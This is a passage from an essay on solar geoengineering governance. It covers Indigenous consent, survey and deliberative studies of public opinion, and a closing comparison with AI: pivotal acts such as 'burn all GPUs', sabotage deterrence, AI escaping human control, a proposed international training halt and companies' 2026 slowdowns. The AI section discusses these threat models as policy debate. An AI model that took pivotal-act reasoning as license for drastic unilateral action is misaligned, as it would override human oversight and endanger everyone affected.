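Indigenous peoples have a separate claim, because the states that govern them have often ignored their interests. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, governments should consult them through their own representatives in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent to measures that may affect them. This means Indigenous peoples should be able to decide without pressure, before work begins, and with the relevant facts. The declaration is not a binding treaty, and lawyers disagree about whether it creates a veto or only a duty to seek agreement in good faith.

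The claim to consent is strongest when somebody wants to use a people's land or the air above it. *How Solar Geoengineering is Clouding Issues of Tribal Consent* (Beaumont, 2024) describes two balloons that released sulphur dioxide on their way from Reno, Nevada, to Northern California in February 2023, and the questions this raised about tribal authority. If consent depends on authority over a place, as it does when somebody walks uninvited through a garden, the release could have required tribal consent even though the amount was harmless.

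Deployment would affect every Indigenous people on Earth, so requiring consent from each would raise the same problems as requiring unanimity. The Saami Council's objection to the Kiruna flight raises this difficulty because the objection was mostly about deployment. Risse (2023) describes the dispute as "Harvard University vs. Indigenous Voices" in the subtitle of *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change*.

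One compromise would give Indigenous peoples their own representatives in any global decision, and a stronger right to refuse flights and experiments on their territory. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and campaign groups, took a step towards such representation in October 2025. According to *Governance and Policy*, it called for a geoengineering policy developed through an inclusive process that respects Indigenous peoples.

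### What the large surveys found

Baum, Fritz and colleagues surveyed 30,284 people in 30 countries and 19 languages for *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies* (2024). Each person answered questions about one randomly assigned group of technologies: solar geoengineering, planting trees and similar ways of storing carbon in ecosystems, or engineered carbon removal. Solar geoengineering was among the least popular options everywhere, but people in the Global South supported it significantly more than people in the Global North did.

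People in the South were also more worried that solar geoengineering would weaken emissions cuts and distribute risks unfairly between rich and poor countries, so their support for the technology did not mean they trusted the countries that might control it. People in the North worried more about side effects and threats to people and nature.

Respondents in the South were about eight years younger on average, and 53% had experienced a major natural disaster in the past three years, compared with 33% in the North. Once Baum and colleagues accounted for each country's average age, being in the South no longer made a significant difference to support. This does not prove that youth causes support, because only 30 countries took part and the younger ones also tend to be poorer and hotter.

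Baum and colleagues also asked which policies would be necessary before anyone used the technologies. For solar geoengineering, 61% of respondents in the South and 45% in the North chose national support and funding for research. Bans and moratoria were among the least popular choices, which the team took to mean that the public had limited interest in such proposals. This is hard to judge from the question, because someone who never wants the technology used has no obvious reason to choose conditions for its use.

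Smaller studies suggest more reluctance. In *Public opinion about solar radiation management* (2024), Contzen, Perlaviciute and colleagues surveyed 2,248 members of the public and 4,583 students in 20 countries, who thought solar geoengineering would be only slightly effective. *Perceptions of climate engineering* drew on interviews in the South Pacific, sub-Saharan Africa and the North American Arctic, where interviewees were willing to consider it because they were desperate for solutions. Desperation is a weak basis for consent, especially when the countries seeking that consent caused much of the problem.

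### Belief in chemtrails

Some people think the decision to deploy solar geoengineering has already been made without them. *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* (Buck, Shah and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,076 Americans. About 20% thought it somewhat or completely true that the government was secretly spraying harmful chemicals from aircraft, and 39% were unsure. When asked about a government programme to counteract global warming, about 21% believed there was one and half were unsure.

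It is unclear whether belief in chemtrails is growing. In a 2010 survey of Americans, Canadians and Britons, 2.6% thought the secret programme was completely real and 14% thought it was partly real. In a 2016 American survey, 9% thought it was completely real and between 19 and 29% partly real. The share of firm believers has risen since 2010, but the combined share of firm and partial believers was lower in Buck's survey than in 2016. The surveys used different samples and answer options.

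Few people seem to think much about chemtrails. When Buck and colleagues asked people what first came to mind about solar geoengineering, only 1.3% mentioned them. Belief in chemtrails was more common among people who were conservative, religious, younger or female, or who had less education or income.

Buck's team calls many of these beliefs "para-environmentalism", meaning that they resemble ordinary environmental worries about pollution and powerful companies but lack evidence. One Californian told the researchers that snow samples were full of aluminium and barium, and blamed jet fuel for the disappearance of birds and bees. The interviews support this interpretation better than the survey, in which people who identified strongly as environmentalists were no more likely than others to believe in chemtrails.

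People who held these beliefs were less likely to support research. Buck and colleagues suggest giving people accurate information before false beliefs take hold, but warn that merely correcting believers may confirm their fear that elites are manipulating them. They recommend conversations in which experts answer questions, perhaps through local universities.

### Why the answers move

Most people have never considered solar geoengineering. Resources' *Nature vs. Unnature*, an interview with the psychologist Kaitlin Raimi, reports that 15 to 25% of people had heard of it in studies that asked. Respondents who know nothing about the subject have to form an opinion from the survey's description, so its wording can greatly affect their answers. Baum and colleagues accept that their respondents may have given uninformed "pseudo-opinions".

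In YouGov's *Dimming the sun, brightening clouds, planting forests*, a British poll taken while ARIA's plans were in the news, 16% were willing to support SAI and 36% were unwilling, compared with 31% willing and 25% unwilling for marine cloud brightening. YouGov's article describes SAI as adding gases "like sulfuric acid, hydrogen sulfide or sulfur dioxide" to the stratosphere, and cloud brightening as spraying a mist made from seawater. People may have had good reasons to prefer cloud brightening, but many probably preferred it just because it uses seawater rather than acid. Raimi likewise finds that people's views depend partly on how natural a method seems.

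American surveys on research vary even more. Buck and colleagues compare their result with earlier ones by Mercer, Mahajan and Rosenthal.

| Survey | Support research | Oppose research |
|---|---|---|
| Mercer, 2010 (with Canada and Britain) | 72% | 14% |
| Mahajan, published 2019 | 81% | At least 7% |
| Rosenthal, published 2023 | 50% | 16% |
| Buck and colleagues, published 2025 | 33% | 44% |

Buck's team warns against concluding that Americans have turned against research. They had introduced the subject with a paragraph that mentioned several risks, and other studies suggest that negative messages affect support more than positive ones do. The paragraph probably does not fully explain why they found much less support than Rosenthal did, because they based it on Rosenthal's.

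Politics may partly explain differences in public support. In Buck's survey, half of Democrats supported research, compared with 19% of Republicans. *Not yet partisan* (Koski and Manson, 2026) starts from the lack of partisan attention to solar geoengineering and explains attitudes through deeper cultural beliefs. Both findings can be true if voters lean in different directions before party leaders make the subject a priority. Voters' views could become much firmer once leaders do.

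### What people think after 17 hours

In deliberative studies, participants learn about a subject before giving their opinions. In autumn 2025, 52 people from across the UK spent more than 17 hours discussing solar geoengineering and heard from 19 specialists. Most had never heard of the idea and at first compared it to science fiction, according to *Solar radiation modification: a public dialogue* (Hopkins Van Mil, 2026). SRM360 quotes one participant who decided, after hearing about the methods, that "it's not completely crazy".

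By the end, many participants strongly supported research, particularly computer modelling, if it followed ethical principles. They showed little support for large experiments or deployment, which many saw as a last resort. Participants wanted research to do no harm, to leave emissions cuts unaffected and to involve all countries, especially the most vulnerable. They doubted that countries would ever agree on deployment, and disagreed about whether to bar private companies from research or just regulate them strictly.

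Discussion therefore moved participants from surprise to setting conditions, but they did not all agree. A few supported or opposed solar geoengineering on principle throughout. Learning how serious climate change was, meeting researchers and discussing world politics all changed minds, though the organisers did not track which evidence had which effect. Time alone may also matter. Buck and colleagues cite work by Braun and others in which people became more accepting of solar geoengineering the longer they had to absorb new information.

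Participants in earlier British workshops reached similar conclusions. In 2012, they gave conditional support to the SPICE balloon test but refused to endorse deployment without international control. In the United States, Kaplan, Nelson and colleagues (2019) organised day-long forums in Boston and Phoenix with 171 people. Jinnah, Talati and Alice Siu of Stanford University planned moderated discussions on a much larger scale and hoped eventually to hold them in 35 countries, focusing on those most vulnerable to climate change.

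These groups are not representative samples of the electorate. The British organisers recruited from people who had already volunteered for other public discussions, so participants were probably more interested in public affairs than the general public. NERC, which funds modelling of solar geoengineering, commissioned the dialogue. An oversight group and an independent evaluator reduced the risk of bias, but different speakers might still have led participants to different conclusions.

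### From opinions to permission

Supporters and opponents of research both cite public opinion to claim more backing than they have. The May newsletter's headline on the British dialogue said that Britons back small-scale research, but only some of the 52 participants explicitly supported small outdoor experiments. The organisers recommended a separate dialogue on the subject because they had not explored it in depth. On the other side, more than 159,000 people signed a petition to make geoengineering illegal in Britain, which led to a parliamentary debate in June 2025. The signatories feel strongly, but they make up only about 0.2% of the population.

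Baum argues in *Global Surveys Challenge Assumptions on Public Opinion of SRM* that the public is more supportive of solar geoengineering than many people assume. The 30-country survey refutes the claim that people everywhere reject it outright, but it cannot show that African ministers are wrong to call for non-use, because ministers also have to consider who would control a programme. People in the Global South who liked the technology had doubts about that too.

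Public attitudes are also weak evidence of how governments or companies would behave, and the earlier experiments on moral hazard have the same limitation. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025) found that balanced information did not reduce average support for emissions cuts, and concluded that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research. In an online discussion, the political scientist Olaf Corry called this conclusion a huge leap.

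Surveys and workshops are more useful for learning what conditions people would attach to research. A funder could reasonably cite the British dialogue as a reason to publish results or to study the effects on poor countries, but a government could not cite it as permission to deploy, since 52 Britons cannot consent for anyone else. Even a perfect poll showing 80% support for SAI across the ten countries in the example would not mean that the farmers who lost their rain had agreed to it.

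## Comparison with unilateral AI deployment and pivotal acts

Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) study solar geoengineering because it looks cheap and valuable, yet nobody has deployed it. Jeffrey Heninger wrote one such case study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He estimates that SAI would directly cost $1 to 10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1 to 10 trillion a year by mid-century, and that a large country might gain about $10 billion a year on balance. He reasons that if countries have passed this up, they might also choose not to build human-level AI after it becomes feasible.

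Heninger thinks countries have held back because they do not know that the risks are small, and that opponents have kept them from finding out by preventing the research. In his account, most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, which discourages funders, and small campaign groups block the few experiments that researchers propose. His main lesson for AI is that preventing research can prevent deployment.

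This gives the opponents too much credit. No country has a fleet that could cool the planet, so none has had a chance to give in to the temptation. Heninger also treats the risks of SAI as much smaller than those of climate change, but the Royal Society is less confident about this. His lesson about research is still plausible for a technology at an early stage, but AI companies are well past that stage.

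Armstrong had made the same connection, using future AI as his example of where society's safeguards against the unilateralist's curse might fail.

### What a pivotal act is

The most extreme proposal for acting alone with AI is the pivotal act, an idea associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, defines it as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes even curing cancer. Raising humanity's chance of a good outcome from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but raising it from 50% to 51% would not, though it would be very welcome. Copying fifty researchers' minds into computers and running them 10,000 times faster would qualify, because each could then do about 27 years of work in a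 day.

In practice, people mostly use "pivotal act" for a single decisive action, usually with a powerful AI, that ends the danger of someone else building a catastrophic one. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* criticizes some people's use of the term for anything that delays artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities across the board, by a few years or decades. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would similarly fail the strict definition because it would mask warming only while aircraft kept releasing aerosols.

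Yudkowsky set out his reasons in 2022 in *AGI ruin*. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Two years after one actor becomes able to destroy the world with AGI, about five others will be able to as well.
2. If the powerful actors all hold back, they only postpone the danger, unless progress in both chips and software stops everywhere.
3. A weak, safe AI does nothing to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one.
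4. So while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it to prevent everyone else from building an AGI that would kill people.

His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips companies use to train AI. He says he does not advocate this and that it slightly overstates how powerful the AI would need to be. But he argues that no act weak enough to be safe would work, because if one did, people could carry it out now without AGI. He would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, because he expects the alternative to kill everyone.

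The exception in the second step is important because nobody would need a pivotal act if governments could stop AI progress everywhere. MIRI now argues for an international agreement to do that.

### Critch's objection and the replies

Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue. He denies that the first developer of a safe AGI should therefore attack the others. Before it had AGI, that developer would probably have other surprising capabilities. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology.

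Critch also thinks that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. A company with such a plan would need staff willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and they might come to distrust one another too. Rivals would hear about the plan from former employees, and fear for their own safety would lead them to take more risks to win. He supports developing ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but he does not want AI companies to control them.

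A forum post titled *Claim* uses a simple game to suggest that credible plans for a pivotal act could drive a race. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. Racing causes a catastrophe with probability p. Both developers value a catastrophe at −1 and the status quo at 0. If there is no catastrophe, the winner controls all later AI development and gets u₁, while the loser gets u₂.

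Suppose p is 0.4, u₁ is 0.5 and u₂ is −0.5. Suppose also that a second racer adds no further risk and that each racer is equally likely to win. A developer then gets:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −0.7 |
| Developer races | −0.1 | −0.4 |

Neither developer would start a race, but each would join if the other started one. The benefit of joining is (1 − p)(u₁ − u₂)/2, or 0.3 here. If the loser could expect decent treatment, raising u₂ from −0.5 to 0.3, the benefit would fall to 0.06. A plan to shut down every rival makes losing worse, so it gives rivals a stronger reason to race. The post presents its full results without a careful check, but this part needs only arithmetic.

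Defenders of pivotal acts doubt that outsiders would help. One commenter on Critch's post pointed out that "humanity should do X" isn't a plan for someone who can't persuade the United Nations to care. Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that many people and institutions could together change humanity's course through a series of smaller acts. One example is a worldwide "immune system" that would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI.

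In reply to Critch, Yudkowsky asked who would control those devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He is right that many institutions acting together can be as coercive as one company. Involving them would still help, because more people would check the reasoning first and rivals would have less to fear from a body they belonged to.

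Much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is if nobody acts. Suppose a pivotal act has a 30% chance of causing one. Someone who puts the chance at 95% without the act will think it greatly reduces the danger, while someone who puts it at 10% will think the act triples it. If any of several developers could act, the most frightened one would decide for everybody, just as the most alarmed government could declare a climate emergency.

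### Feature by feature

The table separates the ordinary business of building and selling advanced AI from a pivotal act, because they resemble SAI in different ways.

| | SAI | Building and selling advanced AI | Pivotal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | About ten states, and perhaps only two against strong opposition | A small number of companies, but more as costs fall | Whoever first controls a powerful enough AI |
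| Who gains | Every country that wants the cooling | Mostly the developer and its customers | In theory everyone, but the actor gains enormous power |
| Cost | Tens of billions of dollars a year for each degree, with no sales | Tens of billions of dollars, which sales may repay | Mostly the cost of building the AI |
| Visibility | High for a full fleet | High for products, low for training and research | Probably low until it happens |
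| Speed | Decades for 1°C | Months or a few years between large advances | Fast enough to finish before rivals catch up |
| Reversibility | Easy at first, dangerous later | Possible for a model on the developer's own computers, but not for one that others have copied | Probably none |
| Effect on others' ability to act | They can still add cooling or try to cancel it | Small, unless one developer gets far ahead | Removes it |

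Because the aerosol has to be renewed, other states have a safeguard that they lack with AI. An SAI operator has to keep hundreds of aircraft flying, so opponents can try every year to bargain, withhold spare parts or close an airfield. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone who obtains its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) can run it without the developer's help. A government could force a company to switch off its own computers, but it could not recall copies that had already spread.

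The financial incentive to deploy is also stronger for AI than for solar geoengineering. A state that cooled the planet would earn nothing directly, and only its suppliers would make a profit. AI developers can sell their product to almost anyone and raise money from investors who expect future sales. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). By Hartzmark and Shue's estimate, that would pay for at least four years of full-scale SAI.

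AI's costs are also falling in a way that aircraft costs are not. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability drops by about two thirds each year, according to research cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). The number of capable actors could therefore grow much faster for AI than for SAI.

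### Why the free driver fits badly and the curse fits better

An AI developer resembles a free driver because it can impose a risk on the whole world without anybody's agreement. But in Weitzman's model, the state that wants the most cooling sets the final level, because nobody has a reason to add more once that state has what it wants. An AI developer has more reason to hurry when it sees a rival advance, so the most eager developer sets a pace that the others try to match or beat.

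Caution about AI has more in common with cutting emissions than with forgoing SAI, because each developer would prefer the others to bear the cost of slowing down. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI said pausing the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September 2026 had a real competitive cost. A country that forgoes SAI has no equivalent cost, because it loses no customers to a country that goes ahead.

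The unilateralist's curse applies when several well-meaning developers each judge whether a powerful model is safe enough to release. But profit gives them another reason to release it, and better safety tests would not remove that reason. Developers also learn less from their rivals' behaviour than governments considering SAI can learn from other states. A government that favours SAI can see that every other capable state has held back, whereas an AI developer sees its rivals continuing and may take this as reassurance, even if they are only afraid of losing.

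The unilateralist's curse fits a pivotal act much better. The act would happen once and be very hard to undo, and whoever carried it out would claim it was for everyone's good. Yudkowsky's scenario has six actors, the leader and the five that catch up. If each acted on its own estimate of the act's value, and the act's true harm equaled one standard deviation of the errors in those estimates, the chance that at least one would go ahead is about 65%.

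A defender of pivotal acts can use the same model. If each of the five followers might wrongly judge its own AGI to be safe, the chance that at least one does is 58%, and the leader could prevent this by stopping them all. But the leader would then be trying to solve the unilateralist's curse with another unilateral decision. Bostrom and colleagues prefer letting a group decide, which would reduce both kinds of mistake but requires a group that can act in time and enforce its decision.

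### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might try to stop a rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version of this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, covertly at first and perhaps eventually by force. Each state would know this and so would not try. The paper argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, it suggests that states agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let others see more of what happens inside them.

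The threat of attack is in one respect more believable for AI than for SAI, because destroying a data centre would do the attacker little direct harm, whereas destroying a mature SAI fleet would cause a termination shock that would also hurt the attacker's own people. In both cases the target might have nuclear weapons, so an attack meant to be limited could still start a war.

It would be much harder to know when to act against an AI project than against a geoengineering one. A fleet of high-flying tankers has one obvious purpose and takes years to build, whereas the same data centre can answer customers' questions one week and train a dangerous model the next. In the *Summary* (2026) of its research on AI governance, MIRI also argues that states would have to detect a threatening project and respond before it became dangerous, and that the attempt could raise tensions and lead to war. MIRI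 adds that even if states gave up racing for dominance, they might still, for economic reasons, build systems powerful enough to escape human control.

Deterrence also makes private plans for a pivotal act more dangerous. A company that intended to shut down every other AI project would be making the kind of bid for dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage. States might therefore attack the company well before it had an AI capable of carrying out its plan.

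### A halt compared with non-use

MIRI prefers an international ban. Scher and colleagues, who work there, want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. That could take decades. Their agreement measures training by the total number of calculations involved:

| Size of training run | Rule |
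|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ calculations | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Free |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the agreement would allow. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI systems and develop specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars.

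The agreement would also ban research into better training methods, because they would soon make a limit on calculations ineffective. If the calculations needed for a given ability keep falling by two thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take 10²² in just over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Biermann and colleagues also want to stop solar geoengineering research before it produces usable technology, although they would identify forbidden projects by the projects' stated aims.

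The two proposals differ most in who joins first. The non-use campaign would start with willing countries, most of which could not deploy SAI alone, and hope that stigma influences the rest. Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China, which would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go further if those failed. This approach deals with countries outside the agreement, which are the main weakness of non-use, but it needs the consent of the two governments with the most to give up.

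An AI halt has one practical advantage, which is that frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. SAI similarly depends on the makers of large jet engines, although the non-use campaign has not tried to take advantage of this. But countries would give up far more by joining an AI halt than by signing the non-use agreement, because they would be restricting one of their most valuable industries rather than forgoing a technology that nobody has yet deployed. They would also have to monitor thousands of researchers, and perhaps tens of thousands.

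Scher and colleagues accept that some governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. They also acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist, so they propose reaching it in stages.

MIRI's fallback is to first build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development if governments choose to. This resembles the cautious version of the argument from climate emergency, which is to prepare SAI without agreeing to use it. An off switch is easier to defend because a government that used it by mistake could let development resume, whereas one that used SAI by mistake might already have harmed its neighbours' harvests. Opponents could still object, as they do to SAI research, that having the means makes their use more likely.

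### AI companies' restraint in 2026

Until 2026 there was little evidence of how AI developers would behave if caution became expensive. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed almost at once. OpenAI also took a costly pause that month and used it for safety work, according to Yicai. Six technology companies also signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

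Amodei went further on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pre-training its next model, which it had planned to start in November, until at least January. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. The company wanted stronger safeguards first and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, which would last at least six weeks. Smaller research projects continued, so the company would make up some of the lost time.

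These decisions are better evidence of restraint than anything governments have done about SAI, because the companies gave up something they could have had. They are also small. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A six-week wait by every leading American developer would have used up roughly a quarter of that lead. Each company also decided for itself when to stop and what counted as safe enough to continue.

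Despite the delay, Anthropic's share price rose 16% that day, though a broker had also just recommended the shares and the company had joined a major stock index. A longer Chinese version of the UA.News article cites a Yahoo Finance warning that the effects could appear in the second half of 2027 if the pause continued past January.

Amodei himself does not think voluntary restraint is enough. He wants Congress to require independent testing, let a regulator block dangerous models, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. At first, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. OpenAI responded within hours by proposing a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. It did not say what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

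Critch had hoped that developers would bring in outsiders instead of planning to act alone, and this has partly happened. Critics see a commercial motive in this. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. Stardust faces a similar suspicion when its staff propose an SAI treaty that would require particles like its own. In both cases, a commercial motive is a reason to have someone else write the rules, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

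Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal problem, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law requiring one would settle the question, but President Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, also disagrees with Amodei and Altman, who think the industry needs to slow down.
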